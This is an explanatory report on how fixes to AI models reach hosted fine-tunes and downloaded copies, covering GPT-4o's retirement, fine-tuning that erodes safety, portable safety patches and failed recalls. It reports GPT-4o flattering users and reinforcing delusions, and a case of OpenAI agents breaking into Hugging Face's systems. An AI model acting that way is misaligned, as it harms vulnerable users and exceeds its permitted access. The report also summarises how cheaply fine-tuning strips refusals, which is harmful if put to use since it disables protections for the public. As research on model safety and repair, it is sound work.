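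Developers kept access to GPT-4o for longer than ChatGPT users did. OpenAI shut down the alias chatgpt-4o-latest on 17 February 2026 and the oldest dated snapshot on 23 October. It is due to shut down the last two snapshots on 14 January 2027, about 17 months after it first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

Many of the users who objected to GPT-4o's removal were attached to its manner. One, quoted by Fortune, wrote that other models could say "I love you" but only GPT-4o "made me feel it". The #keep4o movement, which campaigned to save the model, called the removal a "calculated breach of trust" in its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) and complained that OpenAI had not given the "plenty of notice" it had promised.

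Others thought OpenAI had kept the model too long. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports that a critic named Terre argued GPT-4o was prone to flattering users and reinforcing delusions, and that users' devotion to it was evidence of the danger. In August 2025 the parents of a sixteen-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that the model had encouraged him. In November, plaintiffs in seven more suits accused the company of releasing the model despite internal warnings that it was too sycophantic. OpenAI has denied responsibility for the teenager's death.

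A hospital that delays patching a server is usually worried about downtime or side effects, not the fix itself. Many of GPT-4o's supporters, however, objected to the correction. Fortune reports that they disliked the newer model partly because of guardrails OpenAI had added to detect possible health concerns and discourage the kind of relationship they had formed with GPT-4o. Better notice and easier migration would not win over these users, because they want to keep the behaviour that OpenAI set out to change.

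The campaign was still active in October 2026. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), reports that one supporter proposed that OpenAI publish GPT-4o's weights as an archive, without the training data or methods. OpenAI would then no longer have to pay to run the model, but it could no longer retire it either.

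## Fine-tuned derivatives: why a fix to the base model does not carry over

Many organisations fine-tune a released model on their own examples, or download a version that somebody else has fine-tuned. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, counted about 2,700 derivatives of four small base models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. If a developer corrected one of those base models, its existing derivatives would not change.

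### Why the correction is missing

Let θ₀ (theta) stand for the weights of the base model. Fine-tuning adjusts these weights, and Δ (delta) is the full list of adjustments. The derivative's weights are therefore

θ₀ + Δ

Later the developer finds a fault in the base model and trains it further, which adjusts the original weights by p. The repaired base is

θ₀ + p

The owner of the derivative still has a file containing θ₀ + Δ, and nothing adds p to it. A Java program can switch to a fixed version of Struts because Struts is a separate component, but most derivatives don't store the base separately. Each number in the file is the sum of an old weight and its adjustment.

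An owner who has the weights could do the addition by hand. If the developer has published both versions of the base, subtracting the old one from the new one gives p. Adding p to the derivative gives

θ₀ + Δ + p

Some owners keep Δ in a small separate file, called an adapter. They can get the same sum more easily by loading the adapter onto the repaired base instead of the old one.

Either way, the result may be worse than hoped, because Δ and p can interact. Each layer of a model takes the previous layer's output as its input, so the effect of changing one weight depends on the others. For example, a hypothetical model might have only two weights, a and b, and a tendency to refuse dangerous requests equal to a × b.

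| Version | a | b | Refusal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, θ₀ | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Repaired base, θ₀ + p | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Derivative, θ₀ + Δ | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Derivative with the patch, θ₀ + Δ + p | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The patch adds 3 points to the base but only 1 to the derivative. If f(θ) is the score of a model with weights θ, the interaction is

I = [f(θ₀ + Δ + p) − f(θ₀ + Δ)] − [f(θ₀ + p) − f(θ₀)]

The first bracket is the patch's gain on the derivative, and the second is its gain on the base. Here, I = 1 − 3 = −2. A value of zero would mean the patch worked equally well on both. The same formula applies to the owner's task, where p may disrupt what the fine-tuning added.

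*TRACE* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of combining a safety patch with a customer's changes. One was RESTA, an earlier method that adds a general safety patch at an adjustable strength. As the strength increased, the share of safe answers from a maliciously fine-tuned model rose from 10.5% to 74.4%. Over the same range, the score of another customer's model for summarising conversations fell from 50.4% to 6.3%. Some of that damage may come from the patch itself and would also appear on the base model, but the customer's summaries get worse either way.

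### Four choices for the owner

The most thorough choice is to repeat the fine-tuning on the repaired base model. This requires the original training examples, which people who downloaded someone else's derivative often lack. In *SafeTune*, a software library for measuring and repairing fine-tuned models, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) estimate that retraining with added safeguards takes hours. The owner must then test the new derivative and adapt the application. Kim found that adapting the application took far more code for fine-tuned models than for ordinary ones.

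A portable patch is quicker because somebody makes it once for a base model, and owners of derivatives apply it without retraining. They need access to the weights, or at least to the way the model receives its input, and must know which base model their derivative came from.

Owners can also put a filter around the derivative and leave the fault in its weights. Finally, they can do nothing, which is reasonable if the fault does not affect their use of the model. A company that uses a derivative only to sort its own invoices can probably ignore a fault in advice about children's medicines.

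Seth and colleagues argue that whoever fine-tuned a model is usually best placed to measure and repair a loss of safety. This is plausible because that person has the training data and knows the intended use. If so, the original developer is most likely to discover a fault in the base model but has to rely on people it may not know to correct the fault in their versions.

### How fine-tuning weakens safety training

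A derivative can also have safety faults that its base never had. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. They had GPT-4 grade each model's replies to 330 harmful requests from 1 to 5. After fine-tuning, the share of replies with the worst grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2.

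Nobody had designed the Alpaca data to make a model unsafe. When the researchers deliberately tried to make GPT-3.5 Turbo unsafe, fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 and raised the share of replies given the worst grade from 1.8% to 88.8%. Mixing safety examples into the Alpaca data helped, but about 20% of replies still received the worst grade.

Those models are long out of date, but Seth and colleagues found the same problem in newer small ones. They fine-tuned four models on harmless data covering up to five subjects, producing 16 derivatives, and measured how often each refused harmful requests on seven benchmarks. Fifteen refused less often than the model they came from. Fine-tuning on mathematics reduced the average refusal rate by at most 5.6 percentage points, while general instructions reduced it by 26 to 44 points. The effect of programming data ranged from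 0.3 points on one model to 64.5 on another, whose refusal rate fell from 78.1% to 13.6%. An owner therefore can't judge the drop in refusals from the subject of the training data alone.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises several explanations from earlier research. Safety training may mainly affect the first few words of an answer and a small part of the weights, which would make it easy for later training to overwrite. Researchers disagree about how neatly safety separates from a model's other abilities. This matters for portable patches, many of which rely on the assumption that safety can be strengthened without disturbing those abilities.

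Fine-tuning does not always make a model less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared 14 medical models with their general-purpose counterparts. Seven of the medical models committed fewer safety violations, and the average difference was not statistically significant. The UltraMedical models were consistently safer than their counterparts, while Meditron3 and OpenBioLLM were less safe. Some developers may have added their own safety training, whereas Seth and colleagues measured the effect of fine-tuning without it.

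General safety tests can also miss the fault that matters most to the model's owner. In a case study by Seth and colleagues, fine-tuning a model on 1,035 loan decisions reduced its refusals of ordinary harmful requests only from 91.5% to 87.5%. But on prompts designed to provoke unfair lending, refusals fell from 8.3% to zero, and the share of answers that cited a protected characteristic such as sex or religion rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. A patch combined with adjustments to the model's internal activity restored the 8.3% refusal rate, but 83.3% of answers still cited a protected characteristic, more than before the fine-tuning.

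All this makes retraining on a repaired base less certain to work. The new derivative is θ₀ + p + Δ′, where Δ′ is the change from the second round of fine-tuning. If p consists of safety training, Δ′ may undo some of it. The owner has to check that the fix still works, much as a server owner checks that a patch has installed.

Safeguards during fine-tuning can help. For the model whose refusal rate had fallen to 13.6%, retraining from the base with such a safeguard gave a rate of 89.0%, above the original 78.1%. With a patch that took seconds to apply, the rate was 68.0%. These figures come from single runs. A higher refusal rate is not always better, since a model can refuse harmless requests. One repair method in the library reduced another model's score on school mathematics problems to zero.

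### One patch for many derivatives

Han and Takahashi tested whether a single patch could improve derivatives that other people had published. They used 14 models from two families of small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B. Two were the reference models, which their developers had trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The researchers compared the other 12 with these two on 15 public benchmarks containing 12,538 prompts.

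To make the patch, they ran each reference model on harmful and harmless prompts and recorded its internal state at the end of each prompt. In every layer, the difference between the two averages gives a direction, v, that roughly separates harmful requests from harmless ones. The patch then changes certain weight matrices W in that layer by

ΔW = λv(vᵀW)

The product vᵀW picks out the part of the matrix whose output lies along v, and λ (lambda) sets how much the patch amplifies it. For the small models λ was 0.2, a 20% increase. Making the patch took one or two minutes on a single graphics processor. Anyone running a derivative from the same family can load the patch as an adapter and remove it later.

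The table gives the average scores for the version of the patch that the researchers emphasise. Higher is better in every row.

| Score out of 100 | Llama reference | Llama derivatives | With patch | Qwen reference | Qwen derivatives | With patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 55.8 | 50.9 | 59.3 | 64.0 | 64.7 | 68.2 |
| Resistance to cyber misuse | 61.0 | 56.1 | 59.1 | 62.3 | 60.1 | 69.0 |
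| Answering harmless requests | 27.4 | 30.0 | 27.9 | 46.4 | 26.3 | 24.4 |
| General ability | 16.9 | 7.3 | 7.3 | 31.2 | 22.0 | 22.6 |
| Average of the four | 40.2 | 36.1 | 38.4 | 51.0 | 43.3 | 46.1 |

On average, the Llama derivatives scored 4.2 points below their reference, and the patch recovered about 2.3 of these points, or 55%. The patch more than made up for the loss in safety but restored none of the lost general ability, which was the largest loss.

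The 4.2-point average loss also overstates the effect of fine-tuning, because one of the eight Llama "derivatives" is the raw model from before the reference's safety training. That model scored 15.5 points below the reference. Without it, the average loss is about 2.6 points.

On the Qwen models, the patch recovered 2.8 of 7.7 points, or 36%. The main problem with these derivatives was refusing too many harmless requests, which the patch made slightly worse. They had not become less safe on average. Another version of the patch raised their resistance to cyber misuse by 26.8 points but lowered their score for answering harmless requests by 21.8.

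Averages across derivatives can also mislead an owner. Three of the Llama derivatives got worse overall with the patch, by 1.1 to 2.0 points, so applying it to every derivative without testing would have harmed them. These three least needed the patch, since they had lost the least before it and two of them had scored better than the reference.

The larger models benefited less. Four derivatives of Llama-3.1-8B had lost 6.0 points on average, and the patch recovered only 0.6. The patch raised safety by 5.6 points on four derivatives of Qwen3.5-27B, but these models refused more harmless requests and lost some general ability, so their overall score fell by 0.4. Partial success on a very small model may therefore be a poor guide to how well a patch will work on larger ones.

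The small differences are uncertain because the three AI models that Han and Takahashi used as judges all agreed on only 22.4% of the answers. Relying on one judge could turn a measured gain in safety into a loss. Han and Takahashi also built and tested the patch with prompts from the same benchmarks, though they used different prompts for each. The patch may work less well on unfamiliar requests, and they did not test it against attackers who adapt to it.

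RESTA and the new patch both gained 2.3 points overall on the small Llama models. RESTA did much better here than in the test by Li and colleagues, probably in part because Han and Takahashi used one fixed, moderate strength instead of increasing it to catch a malicious user. The right strength for one derivative may be wrong for another, which makes a universal patch hard to design.

### Patches that developers train in advance

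Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, left the model's weights unchanged and trained a prefix to place in front of every input. The prefix consists of 50 "virtual tokens", lists of numbers that take the place of words but need not correspond to real ones. They trained the prefix first to make the flawed model imitate a safer one, and then to make the flawed model favor the safer model's answers over its own. The vendor can ship the prefix as a 4.71 MB file, compared with about 13 GB for a whole model of the size they tested.

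The researchers measured toxic language, gender bias and compliance with harmful requests. For Llama-2-7B, the share of difficult prompts that produced at least one toxic answer in 25 attempts fell from 99.2% to 12.5%. For Llama-3-8B it fell from 98.3% to 45.8%. The models lost some fluency. Perplexity, which measures how unpredictable the text is to another model, rose from 8.7 to 10.9 for Llama-2-7B and from 8.0 to 14.4 for Llama-3-8B.

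These prefixes do not combine easily, whereas software owners expect to install one patch after another. When Arif and colleagues averaged a patch for toxicity with one for gender bias, every test prompt again produced a toxic answer. When they trained the second patch on top of the first, 83% of prompts did. The best method, training a single patch on both problems in turn, gave 58%, compared with 43% for the toxicity patch alone. A vendor might therefore have to retrain the whole patch for each new fault. Since the researchers trained a separate patch for each model, a heavily altered derivative might also need its own.

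TRACE, the method of Li and colleagues, addresses the interaction with Δ by training an adapter to work with many different values of Δ instead of only with the original base. The developer repeatedly fine-tunes a copy of the base on a mixture of harmful and ordinary examples, which makes it steadily less safe. After each step, the developer trains the adapter to restore refusals in the damaged copy while preserving its performance on ordinary tasks. The developer ships one adapter per base model, and applying it to a customer's model takes about half a second.

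Li and colleagues tested TRACE on derivatives of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. When the training data was entirely harmful, the adapter raised the share of safe answers from between 2% and 18% to 100% in all six tests. When the data mixed harmful examples with a real task, the share was at least 94% with the adapter, and task scores stayed within 1.7 points of their level without it.

This is the best evidence that a developer can repair a derivative without redoing it. But Li and colleagues made all the derivatives themselves, using a few known datasets, while Han and Takahashi took models from the public with unknown and much more varied histories. The high task scores show that the patched models did not simply refuse everything, but not how they handle harmless requests that sound dangerous. Li and colleagues leave these borderline cases, and attackers who adapt, to future work.

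All three patches also address general behaviours, mostly by strengthening refusals. No test involved sending owners a specific factual correction, such as the right dose of a painkiller. A patch that made the model refuse every question about doses would reduce the danger, but would work more like a filter than a correction.

Someone has to apply each of these patches. Whoever runs a derivative has to load Han and Takahashi's adapter, or put the prefix from Arif and colleagues in front of every input. With TRACE, the company that hosts the fine-tune does the work, so the customer need not act. Distributing the adapter also carries a risk, because reversing its sign could weaken refusals. Han and Takahashi therefore plan to release adapters in stages after a review for misuse, which would also delay patches for honest owners.

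### The rules for hosted fine-tunes

Hosting gives the provider much more control over derivatives after their release. Stanford HAI's *Can Foundation Models Be Safe When Adversaries Can Customize Them?* (2023), a summary of work by Qi and colleagues, argues that once customers can fine-tune a closed model, its risks resemble those of an open one. The comparison is fair for how easily a customer can remove the safety training, but it is weaker once somebody has found a fault, because the provider can filter a hosted fine-tune or shut it down.

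OpenAI withdrew the option to retrain from some customers before the January 2027 cut-off for active ones. On 7 May 2026 it closed self-serve fine-tuning to organisations that had never used it. On 2 July it stopped new training by organisations that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days.

Existing fine-tunes keep running until OpenAI retires the base model, and in practice OpenAI sets a shutdown date for them as it does for other models. On 22 April 2026 it announced that fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and three other models would shut down on 23 October. Two of those three, babbage-002 and davinci-002, were older models whose unmodified versions were due to shut down on 28 September, 25 days before their fine-tunes.

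For each group, OpenAI named a newer base model as the replacement, such as gpt-5.5 for fine-tuned versions of GPT-4. A customer who moves to the new model without retraining it gets p but loses Δ. This may be acceptable if the newer model can do the task from instructions alone. If not, the customer may keep the faulty fine-tune until OpenAI shuts it down.

A provider could avoid some of this by applying a patch such as TRACE to every fine-tune of a faulty base, since it already holds their weights. The fix would reach them all at once, including those whose owners never read the announcement. It would also change models that customers had tested and might have relied on to stay the same. The average loss on three tasks was small, but the loss could be larger on a particular customer's task, so the provider would need to give notice and let customers test the patched version before removing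 the old one.

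## Downloaded copies: models that no one can update or recall

A provider can patch or shut down a hosted fine-tune because it holds the weights. When a developer publishes a model's weights, everyone who downloads them gets a complete working copy. The developer can release a corrected version later, but the old copies will still work for as long as people keep them.

### Where a weights file goes

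Stable Diffusion 1.5 is an image generator from 2022. The AI company Runway published its weights on Hugging Face, where anyone could download them. A program on the user's own computer can then load the weights and generate images without a connection to Runway or the internet.

People also make new files from the ones they download. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* describes a version converted for Apple's processors, in four variants. ZXC172's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* offers an exact archive copy and a compressed one that stores the model's numbers at lower precision. Hugging Face's *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* describes another conversion, made from somebody's re-upload instead of Runway's original.

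An exact copy of a model has the same content hash as the original, so anyone looking for copies can search for that hash. Compressing or converting a model changes its hash but is meant to leave its behaviour nearly the same. The search would therefore miss these versions, even though they usually keep the original's faults.

### What a patched computer has and a model lacks

A Windows computer checks with Microsoft for patches and can install them automatically. The nearest equivalent for models is a program that loads its model from Hugging Face by name. If the model's developer replaces the file under that name, the program may fetch the new one the next time it checks. But *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) reports that Hugging Face advises developers to pin an exact version as a security precaution. Pinning blocks corrections as well as malicious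 replacements. Neither reaches copies saved on a disk or uploaded under another name.

There is also no list of where a downloaded model is installed. A company can list its Windows computers and see which patches each one has, though Equifax failed to do this for Struts. Hugging Face counts downloads, but this doesn't show how many copies exist, because an automated system may download the same file hundreds of times and a person may share one download with hundreds of others. It does not count downloads of the conversion made from a re-upload.

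Finally, the developer cannot withdraw the model. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) contrast OpenAI's overly flattering GPT-4o update, which the company could reverse, with its gpt-oss-120b release, which it could not, and which had more than 3 million downloads a month. Ordinary software is not much easier to withdraw, since Microsoft cannot switch off old copies of Windows XP. But after WannaCry, Microsoft could at least offer XP's owners a patch that left the rest of their system unchanged. The developer of an open-weight model usually offers a whole new model, which may behave differently in other ways.

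### Flagged files that stay in use

Nguyen and colleagues studied 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a security database had flagged as unsafe by January 2026. They found references to 3,757 of these in public code on GitHub, in 21,313 places across 5,040 repositories (code projects). Developers had also used 136 of the flagged models to make 419 derivatives, which people had downloaded almost 23,000 times.

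These were mostly flaws in the files that could let an attacker run code on the user's computer, not faults in the models' behaviour. Many older model files use a Python format called pickle, which can hold instructions as well as numbers. Opening a malicious pickle file can run those instructions before the model is used. Nguyen and colleagues examined 289 flagged models more closely and found that 237 had flaws of this kind. Another type of flaw, which can run unsafe operations while the model is in use, affected 59. None of the 289 had a known backdoor, a hidden change that makes a model misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger.

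One flagged model, which classifies the sentiment of a text, appeared in 449 repositories and had 24 derivatives. Only four of the 24 had moved to safetensors, a safer format that holds no runnable code. Converting a file to this format does not change the weights, so the owner has little reason to fear that the model's answers will change. Owners have more reason to fear this with a fix to a model's behaviour, so fewer might well adopt one. But this is a single model with few derivatives, and the study does not establish whether the owners of the other 20 knew about the problem.

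The 3,757 figure does not measure uptake either. The remaining 13,220 flagged models may never have had many users, and a reference in code is not always dangerous. The most frequently referenced model was one Hugging Face made for automated tests. When the researchers left out test files and examined how programs loaded the models, they found 553 places where the code exposed its user to the flaw. In 261 of these, the developer had left out or switched off an available safeguard.

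The lack of warnings is more relevant to faults in behaviour. Programmers can get an automatic alert when an ordinary package they use has a known flaw. Nguyen and colleagues found no comparable system for models. Hugging Face may show a warning on the model's page, but a program that loads the model does not pass it on. A developer who discovered that an open-weight model stated the wrong dose for a painkiller would have no better way to reach the people running it.

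### Three attempts at withdrawal

In December 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported that LAION-5B, an index of 5.8 billion online images with their captions, contained links to suspected child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Several companies had used the dataset to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion 1.5.

LAION, the German non-profit that had published the dataset, took it down at once and urged everyone with a copy to delete or clean it. Eight months later it released a corrected version, using child-protection organisations' lists of known illegal images. LAION (2024) reports removing 2,236 suspect links, many of them probably dead. Anyone with an old copy could compare it with the new version and delete the links that the new version no longer included.

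This comparison was dangerous in the same way as comparing a program before and after a patch, because it could have given people a directory of illegal images. However, LAION also removed tens of millions of other entries that its filters rated as likely to be unsafe, which makes the suspect links hard to pick out. LAION complained that it had learned of the problem from a journalist only a day before Thiel's report came out, whereas researchers who find a software flaw normally tell the vendor first.

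Correcting the dataset did not change the models that companies had already trained on the old version. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Thiel called for the withdrawal of the "tainted models" as the next step. On 29 August 2024, Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face. The company described this as a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained, but critics had recently asked it why the model was still available, so the removal may have been a safety recall that Runway preferred not to label as one.

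According to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024), people had downloaded the model from Hugging Face more than 6 million times in the previous month. Civitai, another site for sharing image models, continued to offer it along with hundreds of derivatives. Civitai said it did not know what data the model had been trained on and would act only on evidence of misuse.

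Within nine days, an account with a single member had put the model back on Hugging Face. In April 2025, Hugging Face's *SD v1.5* showed 3.77 million downloads of this copy, a count that normally covers the previous month. In November, Hugging Face still showed 2.36 million. The original address returned only an error message. In *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, the user aki0327 mistook this for a licensing problem and asked for access. A reply recommended the re-upload as having "the same content".

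Withdrawing a model may still limit its use. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* argues that halting downloads can slow a model's spread and that releasing a safer replacement can make the old one obsolete sooner. The download figures for Stable Diffusion 1.5 are consistent with this, as the main copy never became as popular as the original. But the model was already two years old and had newer competitors, so its use would probably have fallen anyway. The figures also leave out downloads of every other copy.

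Acting quickly also did little to recall WizardLM-2, a language model that Microsoft researchers released in April 2024 and deleted a few hours later. In an apology quoted by Android Authority, they said they had "accidentally missed" a required test for toxic output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had already downloaded the model and uploaded it again. The hosting company OctoAI had also put the model into service. It continued to offer the model and published its own tests in *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*. Those tests partly made up for the one Microsoft had missed, but Microsoft had no say in whether the results were good enough.

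### Why people keep the old file

Many holders do not know that a fix exists. The user who saw an error message at Stable Diffusion's old address could not tell from it that the model's training data was in question. Someone who runs a model offline, or uses a product with a model inside it, is even less likely to hear about a fix. Better notices would help, as would an alert when a program loads a model with a known fault.

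Others know about the fix but think it is not worth the trouble. The archive copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 is for testing older software, which needs the original model. A researcher who wants to repeat a published experiment also needs the original. An application's owner may have built prompts and derivatives around the old weights, and replacing them could take weeks. These people resemble the hospitals that put off a patch because of the disruption. An easier fix might persuade them, particularly one of the portable patches that can be added to existing weights.

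Some holders want the behaviour that the developer regards as a fault. In May 2025, under pressure from payment processors, Civitai announced a ban on models made to imitate real people, which people had used to create sexual images without the subjects' consent. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users organised to save the models before the ban took effect and uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, often under names that hid their purpose. Holders can also remove the safeguards from open weights. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 models with their safeguards removed on the site in July 2026.

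Some people prefer an old model for harmless reasons. In a forum post titled *Stable Diffusion 2.1*, a user asks for the return of that withdrawn version because its pictures looked more artistic and "less polished" than those of its successors. Many supporters of GPT-4o similarly preferred its manner to that of later models.

The comparison with software patches fails here because the owner of a vulnerable computer normally wants protection, since an attacker may steal the owner's files. A person who uses a model to make abusive images of someone else gains from the fault and suffers none of the harm, so that person would refuse even a free, effortless patch that worked perfectly. In the formula for the survival curve, such holders belong to f, the share that never gets the fix, and making the patch easier to install does not reduce f.

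Advance notice can make things worse when users can download a model. Six months' warning before a hosted model is retired gives developers time to prepare, but when Civitai gave its users a short period before deleting the banned models, they used it to make copies. Similarly, a developer who announces a fault in an open-weight model tells people who want the fault which version to save.

Deleting copies one site at a time will not reach these people either. Pirate Face's *The permanence layer for sovereign AI* advertises links to open models that "can never be taken down". The links use BitTorrent, in which users send pieces of a file directly to each other, so no central site holds it. The claim is exaggerated, since a download fails once nobody is sharing the file, but a popular model could stay available for many years.

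### The case for open weights

People who hold a model's weights can repair it without waiting for its developer, by fine-tuning it, adding a filter or applying someone else's patch. Owners of unsupported software usually lack the source code they would need to fix it. Holders of the weights can also keep using the model after its developer loses interest or goes out of business, whereas customers of a hosted model lose access when the provider retires it. However, a hospital with a downloaded model may have the legal right to repair it but no staff who know how.

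Openness also makes faults easier to find. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model whose release let independent researchers study the safety of a system close to the best then available. LAION makes the same argument about data. Thiel could find the illegal links in LAION-5B because anyone could inspect it, while most companies do not publish the data behind their models. This is a strong argument for outside access, but a developer could give researchers access without publishing the weights.

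Hosted models can also do serious damage. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026) reports that Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model in its investigation. *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that this happened while the United States was considering restrictions on open weights. The incident shows that defenders benefit from having models of their own. Hosted models are still easier to correct, because OpenAI could change or stop its agents after the breach, while the developer of a downloaded model could not have done so.

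The risk a release adds also depends on what people can already get. Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned it to perform malicious tasks and concluded that it was no more dangerous than existing models. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel call this approach sensible but object that each release raises the level of danger that counts as already available, so a series of developers could all pass the test while the total risk grows. Within weeks of gpt-oss's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba had released models of similar ability without publishing comparable tests.

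The argument from existing alternatives works best for deliberate misuse, because a criminal who cannot get one model will look for another. It has little bearing on accidental harm. If a popular model tells parents the wrong dose of a painkiller, the number of people harmed depends on how many use that model, even if another model makes the same mistake.

### Safeguards that travel with the weights

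A developer who cannot repair copies later has more reason to build protections into the model before release. A separate filter does little to prevent misuse, because anyone with the weights can run the model without it. Refusal training is not much more durable, since fine-tuning on harmful examples usually undoes it within a few hundred steps, each a small adjustment of the weights.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to stop a model from learning dangerous material. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, and removed text related to biological weapons from the training data of some of them. The filter first picked out documents that contained at least two terms from a list. In one version, they discarded all of these, about 8% of the documents. In another, they sent some of them to a small classifier to restore the harmless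 ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the missing subject. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. Their general abilities did not measurably suffer. An attacker with enough text and computing power could presumably still teach a filtered model the subject, but would have to teach much of it from scratch.

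Filtering did not stop a model from using dangerous information supplied to it, for example through a search tool. Another safeguard helped with this, but none of the defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied information. The models were also small and fairly weak. The researchers trained the unfiltered one only until it could correctly answer half the questions in a four-choice test of the relevant biology. A larger model might infer more of what the filter had removed.

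Later work has produced mixed results. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They combined filtering with extra steps during the original training that made the model worse at predicting medical text. An attacker then needed over 20 times as much medical text as with filtering alone to bring the model up to the level of an unfiltered one. The largest reported advantage comes from a model with 1 billion weights, so it is uncertain whether it would hold at the size of today's leading open models.

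Results for image generators are less encouraging. *No Safe Dose* (2026) describes a model trained on data after a filter had removed every image it judged unsafe. The model still produced unsafe images for 16.6% of prompts designed to provoke them. After fine-tuning on entirely safe images, the rate rose to 25.3%. The increase was smaller for models trained with some unsafe images. An owner with no bad intentions could therefore lose much of the benefit of filtering by fine-tuning the model.

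Casper and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because filtering seems to work when it removes most of a technical field, which a model cannot easily reconstruct. It works less well against general tendencies such as toxic language, which a model can pick up from many sources. Results also depend on the details of the filtering, and one attempt to filter data for gpt-oss was ineffective. In computer security, attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge, so a filter strict enough to hinder attackers might make the model useless to defenders.

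Filtering also requires the developer to know in advance what to remove. No one would have filtered out the mistake about painkillers, because no one knew about it. Removing all medical text would probably make the model's advice worse. The developer's best chance is to find faults like this before publishing the weights. The UK AI Security Institute recommends releasing models in stages and giving auditors full access so they can test what happens after fine-tuning. A developer that first offers a model only through its own API can watch how people use it and correct the faults they find while it still controls every copy.

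## What a fix costs when it does not reach everyone

Finding faults before release takes time and money. Whether a developer should spend more on it depends partly on what the same faults would cost to correct later. Later correction can look cheap because the developer pays only part of the cost. Application developers, users and third parties bear the rest, which depends on how many systems get the fix late or never.

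### Four costs and who pays them

| Cost | What it includes | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Making the fix | Diagnosis, further training, testing and release | The developer |
| Adopting the fix | Testing the new version, rewriting prompts, repeating fine-tuning, outages | Application developers, customers with fine-tunes, people who run downloaded copies |
| Harm before the fix comes out | Everything the fault does between the model's release and the fix | Mostly users and other people affected; the developer through lost business or legal claims |
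| Harm on systems that get the fix late or never | Everything the fault does there afterwards | The same people, though the developer may pay a smaller share because it can point to the fix |

A fix for an AI model can take very little time to download. Arif and colleagues calculate that the safety prefix they trained would download in under a second on a typical connection, compared with about 19 minutes for the whole model. Training and testing the prefix take much longer, but the developer does this only once, however many people install it.

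Delaying a fix may not make the developer's own work harder. Many software engineers believe that a fault takes more effort to resolve the longer it stays in a program. Menzies, Nichols and colleagues tested this on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 and found no evidence for it (*Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, 2016). If the same is true of AI models, a developer that considers only its own repair effort has little reason to hurry.

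Installing a fix costs more in total than developing it because every owner pays separately. *Market Segmentation and Software Security* (August, Dao and Kim, 2018) cites studies from 2003 to 2009 that put the cost of ordinary patching at around $1,000 per server, mostly for staff time. At that rate, a fix that cost its vendor $100,000 to develop would cost the owners of 1,500 servers a total of $1.5 million to install.

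### Counting the exposure that remains

Residual exposure gives a rough measure of the fourth cost. For an AI model, it is a sum over the routes by which people use the model:

E = Σ NᵣDᵣ

Nᵣ is the number of deployments on route r, and Dᵣ is the average number of days each goes without the fix. A deployment here means one application, fine-tune or downloaded copy in use.

Suppose that 1,000 deployments share a fault when the developer releases corrected weights. The table follows them for a year, using invented numbers.

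| Route | Deployments | Days without the fix | Deployment-days | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alias | 700 | 1 | 700 | 1% |
| Pinned snapshot | 200 | 180 | 36,000 | 49% |
| Hosted fine-tune | 60 | 365 | 21,900 | 30% |
| Downloaded copy | 40 | 365 | 14,600 | 20% |
| Total | 1,000 | | 73,200 | 100% |

Without a fix, all 1,000 deployments would have had the fault all year, for a total of 365,000 deployment-days of exposure. The fix therefore removes about 80% of the exposure, even though 100 deployments never get it.

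Almost all of the remaining 20% is on routes where someone other than the provider has to act. Redirecting the alias within an hour instead of a day would cut total exposure by less than 1%, while retiring the pinned snapshot after 60 days would cut it by a third, to 49,200.

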